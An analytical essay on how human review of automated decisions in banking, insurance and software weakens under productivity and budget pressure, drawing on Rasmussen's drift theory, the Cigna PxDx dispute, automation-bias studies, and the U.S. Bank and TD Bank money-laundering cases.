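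The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters value preparation more than legislators think. If so, officials may neglect prevention partly because they underestimate how much voters would reward it. Voters may also reward it less because they can't tell whether a programme works, just as a bank's board can't tell whether its underwriters' reviews work. A list of the decisions that reviewers reversed, with an estimate of what each would have cost the bank, might help. The estimates would involve some guesswork, because nobody learns what would have happened to a loan the bank refused.

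### Drift toward the safety limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that standards could slip even if no one was paid a bonus and no manager was mistaken. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm goes broke; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Management moves away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements lead toward the safety boundary, because people keep trying small variations in how they work, and the cheaper and easier ones tend to last.

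Firms protect themselves with several layers of checks, but Rasmussen argued that the layers also hide the drift. When one layer fails, the others usually catch the problem, so the failure has no visible effect. Suppose a lender has underwriters check doubtful loans before approval and auditors check a sample afterwards. The underwriters can skip phone calls, or the auditors can shrink their sample, without consequence as long as the other team stays thorough. But neither team sees what the other is doing, so neither can tell whether its own shortcut is safe.

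Rasmussen's main example was the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to people in separate parts of the business, including cargo, scheduling and passenger management, who were each trying to save time or money and could not see the combined effect. He read the court reports on Bhopal and Chernobyl the same way.

All of these cases ended in disaster, which weakens them as evidence, because many organisations under cost pressure may drift only a little or not at all, and no court investigates those. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the theory is consistent but not how often real firms behave this way. *Drift and Adjustment in Organizational Rule Compliance* applies a similar model to 60 years of recurring regulatory problems in US financial markets. In that model, the benefits of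 production are certain and immediate, while the risks that the rules guard against are distant and uncertain. The same structure can also produce organisations that follow the rules reliably. The NatWest estimates are more direct evidence of drift in lending than either model because they come from the weekly records of a working office.

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps running them, because the cost pressure never stops. Wider safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He preferred to make the boundary explicit, so that staff know when they are near it. To do this, a review team would need to measure how many errors get past its reviewers, and few ordinary management reports include that figure.

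### Two departments under the same target

Suppose a bank has two departments with twelve reviewers each. One checks payments to suppliers that software has matched to invoices, and a wrong payment is discovered the next day. The other checks personal loans that software has recommended, and a bad loan is discovered after three years. The bank's director tells both departments to handle 20% more cases per person, so each needs only ten reviewers. Reviewers work 40 hours a week at £30 an hour, so each department saves £2,400 a week. In each department, the hurried reviewers miss two more errors a week, each costing £5,000.

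By the end of the first week, the payments manager has saved £2,400 and lost £10,000, and she can see both figures, so she asks for her reviewers back. They have been hurrying for only a few days, so their idea of a proper check has barely changed. If the extra errors had cost £500 a week, she would have seen that too and could have justified keeping the saving.

The loan manager sees a saving of £2,400 every week for three years, or about £374,000. By the time the first bad loans surface, the bank has already made 312 of them. These will lose it £1.56 million, and changing the review process can't undo them. Three years is about eight times NatWest's 19-week time constant, so the standard has had ample time to fall. By then the two reviewers who left have other jobs, some of the ten who remain have never worked at the old pace, and the manager who accepted the target may have been promoted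 for meeting it.

The departments started with the same target, savings and equally conscientious staff, so only the delay explains why they diverged. Banks' money-laundering checks probably resemble the loan department's reviews, because a bank may learn of a missed case only when investigators arrive, as eventually happened at U.S. Bank and TD Bank.

### When the standard should hold

If this account is right, fast feedback should protect the standard of review only when the cost of errors falls on the person who controls the review. Suppose the bank sends complaints about wrong payments to a call centre with its own budget. The payments manager would see the £2,400 but not the £10,000, and her department's standard could slip like the other one's, even though its errors surface overnight.

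The standard should also hold when the team has enough capacity. In the NatWest model, the drift starts only when work pressure rises above zero. A target does no harm if it only uses up idle time or accompanies a real reduction in work. First Internet Bank's much shorter compliance reviews, for example, don't by themselves show that anyone is checking less carefully. The bank could find out by planting known errors under both the old and the new process.

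Measuring care directly should also help, provided the measure can detect the shortcuts reviewers take. The 5% limit at the New England bank evidently could not detect them. Where no good measure exists, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports taking reviewers off the speed target altogether.

A minimum time per review would break the link in the second NatWest equation, since the standard could not fall below that minimum. It would not change the first equation, so staff under pressure would still want to spend less time on each case. If the firm enforced the minimum, unfinished files would pile up, and the manager would have to hire people, slow the intake of cases or openly ask for permission to check less.

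## Review that continues in name only

Asking openly for permission to check less is awkward, so a manager can instead keep every review officially in place while reviewers do less checking. The end result is nominal review, a recorded check that cannot change the outcome or never does.

### Three ways to check less

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 automated decisions a week and has staff review 180 of them, spending 40 minutes on each. If it halved that work by reviewing only 90, its review rate would fall from 18% to 9%, and a director who reads the monthly figures would see the cut. If it instead kept all 180 reviews but allowed 20 minutes for each, the review rate would stay at 18%, although anyone who checked the timesheets would see the change.

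The underwriters could also spend the full 40 minutes on each of the 180 files but pay less attention. For instance, they might search the bank statements for evidence that supports the software's recommendation instead of checking whether it is right. The review rate and the hours would stay the same, so a firm that reports only its review rate can lose most of the protection that review provides without reporting any change.

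### A target to double output

The fullest record of review under a productivity target comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company with several hundred engineers, from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within twelve months, and the company did not limit the use of AI tools.

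Output per active developer roughly doubled in ten months, from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The changes also got longer, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment held near 50%. Automated reviewers took up much of the work, and their share of changes went from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human percentages to the growth in volume gives these approximate counts:

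| For every 100 changes before the target | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the share of changes that received comments fell by nearly half. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so reduced effort does not explain the falling share. Reviewers approved most of the additional changes without comment, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

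A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. He et al. did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. Their data show that people reviewed a smaller share of changes, but only suggest that they paid less attention to the ones they did review. After the target, however, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

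Careful review at the company became slower. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The delay across all changes fell back sooner because more of them went without a commented review.

The target's role in this is uncertain. Output barely changed in the month of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further with use, so AI might have overwhelmed the reviewers even without a target. But the company measured success by counting merged changes, which showed that output had doubled but not who had stopped reading the code.

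### Whether the company lost anything

The available measures of quality did not worsen. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature. These figures are consistent with much of the old review having been unnecessary, or with automated reviewers catching what people used to catch.

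These figures would also look like this if the damage were slow to appear. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. When volume triples, the revert share can fall simply because new changes arrive faster than people find the faults in old ones. Neither measure captures outages or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

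Bug-fix changes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than the 1.8-fold rise in all changes per developer. He and colleagues had no data on the underlying faults, so they could not tell whether developers were repairing old mistakes or new ones. They read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out some harm. That seems right for a study that ended ten months after the target. They recommend setting targets for the amount and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

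### The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system

A firm can also have a person sign every decision but leave them almost no time to review it. Journalists and patients have accused the American health insurer Cigna of doing this. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, a company doctor can refuse payment on medical grounds, allegedly without opening the patient's file.

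According to internal documents that Rucker and colleagues obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take about 20 hours at that pace. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said a former Cigna doctor, whose remark Becker's repeated in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

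Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It described PxDx as simple code-matching, without AI, for about 50 cheap tests and procedures such as vitamin D screening. It said the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Cigna also said the check does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It said the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. When codes don't match, Cigna says, a physician receives no more than 50 claims at a time and reviews each one individually, as Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

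In both accounts, software sorts the claims and a doctor signs the denials, but the accounts conflict over what the doctor does before signing. Cigna's description also suggests a defence of very quick review: if a fixed list decides the claim, a doctor's second look may add little, and mistakes are easy to correct. This defence is weakest when a patient's medical history justifies a test that the listed diagnosis does not, because only someone who reads the file would discover that.

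Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the ruling did not establish how long any doctor spent on a request. On that assumption, the judge held that where a plan promised a decision by a medical director, Cigna could not keep that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not be overseeing the software.

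The court's only finding on evidence was that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had said so in a sworn declaration, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict her, so the judge dismissed those three plaintiffs' claims about the system. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Courthouse News in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

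In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two named plaintiffs remained. The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether those two could represent other customers, and the court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. The 1.2-second figure therefore still rests on a press report of internal documents and has not been tested at trial.

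### Automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An underwriter makes an error of commission if she approves a loan on the software's recommendation although the bank statements show that the applicant can't afford it. Overlooking a forged payslip because the software raised no warning would be an error of omission.

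Wrong automated suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

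More recent work has found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered, saw advice and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong AI advice in 143 cases (9.0%) in one group and 20 (3.9%) in the other. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't measure how often people miss what the software overlooks.

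Effort seems to matter as well as trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Lending software also makes correcting a decision more work than accepting it if it approves a loan with one click but requires a written reason for a reversal.

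These laboratory results may overstate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks resembling their own work, and similar studies among the nine found only weak effects. Several of the stronger results came from online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to check the advice properly.

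That explanation is less reassuring about an underwriter with a target of forty files a day than about a radiologist with a patient to protect. Much like the online workers, the underwriter gains from agreeing quickly. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the compliance firm Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. When her firm asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safeguards, 34% chose automation bias, the most common answer.

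### Vigilance when errors are rare

Reviewers find it hardest to stay attentive when the software rarely makes mistakes. Patrick Hall told American Banker that people who find nothing wrong day after day "tune out", even when one error in 10,000 would be very expensive for the bank.

Reviewers stop checking partly out of boredom and partly because experience teaches them to distrust their own suspicions. Suppose a hypothetical underwriter notices something odd in 80% of the files the software got wrong and 5% of those it got right. If the software errs in one file in ten, 64% of the odd-looking files are wrong, and each deserves a phone call. If it errs in one file in 1,000, fewer than 2% of them are wrong, and she makes about 63 calls for every error she finds. If she then stops calling, it is because she has learned, correctly, that her suspicions are usually false alarms. Whether the calls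 are still worth making depends on the cost of an error, which she seldom sees.

Reviewers can lose skill as well as attention. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that a person who nominally reviews an AI system's output may become steadily less able to catch its errors, and argues that hospitals should maintain pathologists' own expertise even if AI can handle the volume. A lender's new recruits may never develop expertise of their own if they have only ever confirmed the software's answers.

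The experiments on automation bias provide little evidence of how large this decline is. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a bank would tolerate in a lending system. The claim that bank reviewers become less attentive when errors are rare rests mainly on older research into how people monitor machines, in aviation and elsewhere, and on the opinions of people like Hall.

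### How to read an override rate

Firms often treat the override rate as a sign of whether reviewers are working. It depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse
- f, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reverse by mistake

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

One number cannot reveal three unknowns. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 recommendations and never reverse a correct one, so that f is zero.

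| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 800 |
| Share that reviewers reverse | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 640 |

The inattentive team lets through sixteen times as many errors as the attentive one, even though their override rates are the same. A high override rate would not show that review is effective either, since reviewers who distrust software can reverse many correct recommendations.

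A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. At Deloitte's hypothetical bank, overrides fell while the model's accuracy held steady, because the analysts had stopped thinking. The same figures could come from analysts who had stopped reversing correct recommendations, which would be an improvement. The accuracy figure may also mislead. If a bank scores its software against the reviewers' final decisions, the software will look perfect whenever reviewers agree with everything.

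A short period without any overrides is weak evidence that real review has stopped. A reviewer who normally overrides one decision in 100 has an 82% chance of overriding none in 20 decisions, but only a 5% chance of overriding none in 300.

The most direct way to tell the two teams apart is to have a second reviewer decide a random sample of the files they left unchanged, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. In a sample of 100, the second reviewer would find six or seven errors from the inattentive team and probably none from the careful one. At 40 minutes a file, this would take about 67 hours. The second reviewer also makes mistakes, so the firm should have a third person review the files on which the two reviewers disagree.

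A firm can learn more by asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the software's. It can then measure how often reviewers abandon a correct decision for a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI, describes this measure.

The measure used in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes from an earlier review of automation bias by Goddard and colleagues. Deciding before seeing the software's suggestion also seems to reduce over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, but it takes up some of the time the software was meant to save the firm.

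Logs can show whether a loan reviewer opened the applicant's bank statements and for how long. They can prove that a review was nominal but not that it was effective, since a reviewer can leave a document open without reading it. The pattern of overrides is more informative. Attentive reviewers should reverse the software's low-confidence recommendations more often than its others. If a lender assigns files at random and one underwriter reverses 5% of recommendations while another reverses 0.2%, at least one of them is probably getting many files wrong. Lenders can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting errors with known answers.

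Successful appeals are one-sided evidence, and they may concern a different process. ProPublica reported that a congressional letter to Cigna, sent after the PxDx report, cited a figure of about 80% for overturned denials. That figure came from requests for approval before treatment, which PxDx does not handle. The share of mismatched claims that Cigna's doctors approved would be more useful. Cigna's public reply includes the share of claims that the software pays automatically (94%), but not how often doctors disagreed with the software about the rest.

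## Monitoring cut to fit the budget: U.S. Bank and TD Bank

An override rate covers only the cases that reached a reviewer. In money laundering detection, software selects those cases, and a bank short of investigators can set it to flag no more than they can review. U.S. Bank and TD Bank both limited their monitoring to fit their budgets, and both later admitted it in documents that describe the decisions in unusual detail.

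### How the threshold sets the workload

American law requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. A large bank handles too many payments for people to check, so it uses monitoring software that applies rules, which TD calls "scenarios" and U.S. Bank called "queries". One rule might flag customers who deposit a lot of cash and wire it abroad within days. When a customer's activity matches a rule, the software raises an alert, and an analyst closes it or passes it on for investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

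Raising no alert on a transaction is in effect an automated decision that nothing is wrong. The alert threshold therefore determines how much human review takes place. At a hypothetical bank, software scores each customer's monthly activity from 0 to 100 by how unusual it is, and each investigator can handle 70 alerts a month.

| Score that raises an alert | Alerts per month | Investigators needed |
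|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,800 | 40 |
| 95 | 1,050 | 15 |
| 98 | 420 | 6 |

The bank can decide which scores deserve investigation and hire enough people to investigate them. Or it can set the threshold at 98 to fit the six investigators it already has. The threshold then depends on staffing, and it will have to rise whenever the bank gains customers without hiring more investigators.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

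U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, based the amount of monitoring it did on the size of its staff. In 2004 it began using a commercial monitoring program called SearchSpace, part of which scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, according to a statement of facts that the bank's parent company agreed with the Department of Justice. The bank reduced that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as its business grew.

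The recorded reason for these cuts was to let investigators concentrate on the bank's 22 queries, which were more likely than the scores to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, its wire-transfer report flagged more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank had between 25 and 30 investigators for much of this period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, an internal document described the alert limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In a December 2009 memo to the chief compliance officer, the head of the anti-money-laundering programme projected that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports that year than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement,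 with only 15.6% more staff. He wrote that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". He got no answer and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

### Testing below the threshold

The 2009 memo also contained evidence from below-threshold testing that the caps were causing the bank to miss reportable cases. In this testing, investigators examine a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert. If hardly any are reportable, the threshold is probably low enough. By October 2009 the bank had tested 47 such cases and filed reports on 17, or 36% (the memo incorrectly gave 26%).

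Later results were worse. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told his superior that between 30% and 80% of the sampled cases had led to reports over the past year, depending on the query. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%. At that rate, if an investigation takes two hours, four more hours of work would have produced one more report.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The employee who wrote the minutes justified this by saying that most customers found by the tests would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but the analysis behind that claim used a small sample and had found that fewer than half would. He left out the main reason, the lack of resources, partly because he knew that the bank's regulator,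 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read the minutes.

Unlike most managers who cut review, those at U.S. Bank could see some of what was lost, because they had a cheap test that worked. But each bad result was a reason to hire more staff, and the bank found it easier to end the test than to pay for them.

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the cap on scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds, which staff had chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610. The thresholds now looked like a judgement about risk, and an outsider would have learned otherwise only by asking how staff had chosen them.

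The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned U.S. Bank against limiting its monitoring to what its staff could handle. The chief compliance officer told the new managers that the OCC already knew about the practice, and he deleted references to caps on the number of alerts from a presentation for the chief executive. An OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the caps in early 2014. FinCEN later fined one of the bank's executives personally.

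### What the caps missed and what they saved

Under a 2015 OCC order, the bank reviewed six-month samples of old transactions. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million of transactions. FinCEN's assessment breaks down the reports by cause.

| Cause | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on scored alerts | 987 | over $220 million |
| Limits on queries | 541 | over $90 million |
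| Unmonitored money transfers at branches | 431 | over $12 million |
| Poor checks on high-risk and cash-vault customers | 162 | over $380 million |

Limits on alerts account for 72% of the reports but less than half of the money. The look-back covered only part of the period when the limits applied, so the total number of missed reports must be higher.

The look-back produced about one report for every 11 new alerts, compared with about one for every two in the below-threshold tests. The comparison is rough because the look-back also covered activity that the tests did not. Still, it is consistent with cases just below the threshold being the most likely to lead to a report, and cases further below being less likely. The bank was wrong to stop at 500, but investigating everything would also have been wasteful.

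By 2018 U.S. Bank employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, roughly 200 of whom it had previously done without. If each of those 200 would have cost $100,000 a year (a figure invented for illustration), the caps saved about $20 million a year, or $100 million between 2009 and 2014. U.S. Bancorp (2018), the parent company, reported penalties of $613 million. It forfeited $453 million to the government and paid $75 million to the OCC and $70 million to FinCEN, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The Federal Reserve (2018) imposed the other $15 million. On these figures, the caps would have looked profitable to anyone who put the chance of such a penalty below about one in six. The calculation leaves out the victims of the crimes behind the money, whose losses don't appear in a bank's accounts.

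Part of the penalty concerned a customer whom the software did flag for review. In April 2011 it raised an alert on the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a jury later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. When an analyst asked the branch to explain a series of withdrawals, an employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert before getting an explanation and filed no report. More alerts would not have fixed this, because the alert was reviewed in name only.

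### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank is the American arm of the Canadian group that now uses AI to prepare mortgage files. In October 2024 it became the first national bank in the United States to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, and it pleaded guilty to other charges as well. Under the plea agreement, the bank and its American parent owed $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

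The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as true, describes a "flat cost paradigm" under which executives expected every department's budget to stay level from year to year. TD spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose about 26%. Two senior officers responsible for the programme praised themselves in their self-assessments for staying within budget.

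A new monitoring scenario costs money to build and more money to run, because people must review its alerts. TD added no new scenarios from 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. At a budget meeting in August 2019, managers postponed one project because "new scenario development means new data and a lot of work effort".

From about 2011, TD's monitoring software did not examine domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers such as wages and bills), most cheques, or transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left out 14.6 billion transactions worth about $18.3 trillion, or 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. Much of this money was presumably innocent, so the total is a poor guide to how much crime took place. Prosecutors connected about $670 million to three money-laundering networks.

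TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, was close to a formality. The bank began offering Zelle in 2017 and in August 2020 added it to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so that activity effectively could not trigger them. In July 2021 TD executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

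U.S. Bank's software could find more suspicious customers than its investigators had time to review. TD's main failure, by contrast, was that it did not run most transactions through its software at all, so they had no chance of reaching a person. Doubling the number of investigators would not have helped catch those transactions. Below-threshold testing would have missed them too, because it samples activity that the software has already examined.

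TD had also largely stopped testing below its thresholds, despite knowing what had happened at U.S. Bank. After the 2018 settlement, a senior TD officer assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below each threshold. From 2018 through 2022, TD tested one of its roughly 40 American scenarios this way.

TD's branch staff noticed some of what its software missed. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash, and he gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. One branch manager told his superiors that tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. Companies in Sze's network also stood out in regular reports to the officer in charge of American compliance. She was the only recipient, but she did not read the reports carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too.

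### What two prosecutions can show

Both banks decided what they would spend and then adjusted their measurement of risk to match. Unlike staff at NatWest's lending centre, who came to regard the shorter time per case as normal, specialists at U.S. Bank and TD kept saying in memos, proposals and test results that the standard was too low. Managers declined to pay for a higher one. A firm can therefore lose risk coverage even if its reviewers don't lower their own standards.

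Two prosecutions can't establish how often this happens, because prosecutors choose serious failures. A bank that limited its alerts to suit its staff and missed little would never have to sign a statement of facts. The reports from the look-back record suspicions, and nobody has shown how many concerned real crimes. Both banks relied mainly on fixed rules, though U.S. Bank also used an unusualness score, and newer software may sort alerts better.

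### AI and the alert queue in 2026

U.S. Bank was short of investigators' time, which AI can save. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. A bank that saved this much time could lower its thresholds and investigate twice as many alerts with the same staff, or keep its thresholds and employ half as many investigators. Software vendors appeal to both aims. In a sponsored presentation, *The backlog that never shrinks* (2026), Alloy offers to clear backlogs and cut the cost of each investigation without adding staff.

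Some products resolve alerts as well as researching them. Castellum.AI, the vendor of one such product, says its agents can resolve up to 95% of screening alerts (Cross, 2026, *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). Screening checks customers against sanctions lists, lists of politically exposed people and unfavourable news. That is a narrower job than judging whether a pattern of payments is money laundering.

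AI still does poorly on full investigations. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes a test of 14 AI models on money-laundering investigations, in which the best model passed only 43%. Such a model might still help an investigator gather evidence, but it would have to be much more reliable to close alerts on its own. Even a low error rate can be misleading. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 500 of which should be reported, and its software closes 9,500 of them and is right about 98% of those. The other 2% are 190 reportable cases, or 38% of all the cases the bank should have reported. The bank would have to investigate a sample of closed alerts to discover this, much as U.S. Bank once sampled below its thresholds. *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* (Karataev, 2026) argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust the machine's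 output.

The software looks better if the alternative is no review. If such a system had examined the 57,000 customers on U.S. Bank's wire report and caught 62% of the reportable cases, it would almost certainly have found more than investigators did by looking at fewer than 100. But it would do harm at a bank that used it to replace investigators who were catching 90%.

### The proposed US rules

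American regulators are rewriting the rules that these programmes must meet. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), proposed in April, would have banks direct more resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. The OCC (2026) and two other agencies proposed matching rules. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in July, which would not require it to consult FinCEN before taking significant supervisory action (Davis Polk, *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement*, 2026).

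After comments closed in June, the consultancy BDO noted that FinCEN had announced no date for a final rule and that banks would have about 12 months to comply with one. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), which the law firm Morrison Foerster published in late October, lists no final programme rule among the third quarter's developments. In November FinCEN separately proposed changes to customer checks. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), one change would write into the rules an exemption FinCEN had already granted, which spares banks from verifying a company's owners each time it opens another account.

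FinCEN's April proposal strongly encourages responsible use of AI and says banks will face no extra risk of enforcement just for trying it. Its discussion of new technology neither approves nor forbids closing alerts without human review. A bank that did so would have to defend the practice under the general requirement to have "reasonably designed" controls and carry them out "in all material respects". FinCEN's examples of failure include controls that lapse because resources have become inadequate, which describes U.S. Bank, and monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, which describes TD.

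Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could take significant action over how it runs the programme only if the failure was "significant or systemic". FinCEN also does not want examiners to second-guess a bank's reasonable decisions about resources. This would let banks stop spending hours on alerts that almost never lead anywhere, which is the kind of reason U.S. Bank gave for favouring its queries. But an alert cap can look reasonable until somebody tests what it excludes. The proposal partly allows for this by telling examiners to ask whether a bank knows, or should know, of shortages that could stop its programme from working. A bank that has stopped testing could more easily say that it did not know, and the examiner would then have to show that it should have.

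## What lenders lose when human underwriters are removed

Lenders eventually learn which of their loan decisions were mistakes, because borrowers either repay or default, whereas compliance staff seldom learn which alerts they were wrong to close. Several lenders have also had people and software decide similar loans side by side. A lender that removes its underwriters loses whatever they add to ordinary decisions, as well as the spare trained reviewers who could take over cases when the model fails. Without those reviewers, a lender could be badly exposed in one year out of ten even if software outperformed underwriters in the other nine.

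### A car lender's experiment

The strongest evidence for automation comes from an American auto lender that randomly assigned loan applications either to human underwriters or to software that decided alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Because assignment was random, the software can't have done better by getting easier cases.

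These were risky borrowers. They paid 18.9% interest on average, and 22.9% of the 141,023 loans in the study defaulted. The software's advantage was about 1.6 fewer defaults per 100 loans.

At this lender, people did about as well as software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. Defenders of human underwriting often say the opposite, that people are most useful on complicated cases such as the self-employed electrician's. The result is awkward for any lender that uses software to decide easy applications and refers the hard ones to staff.

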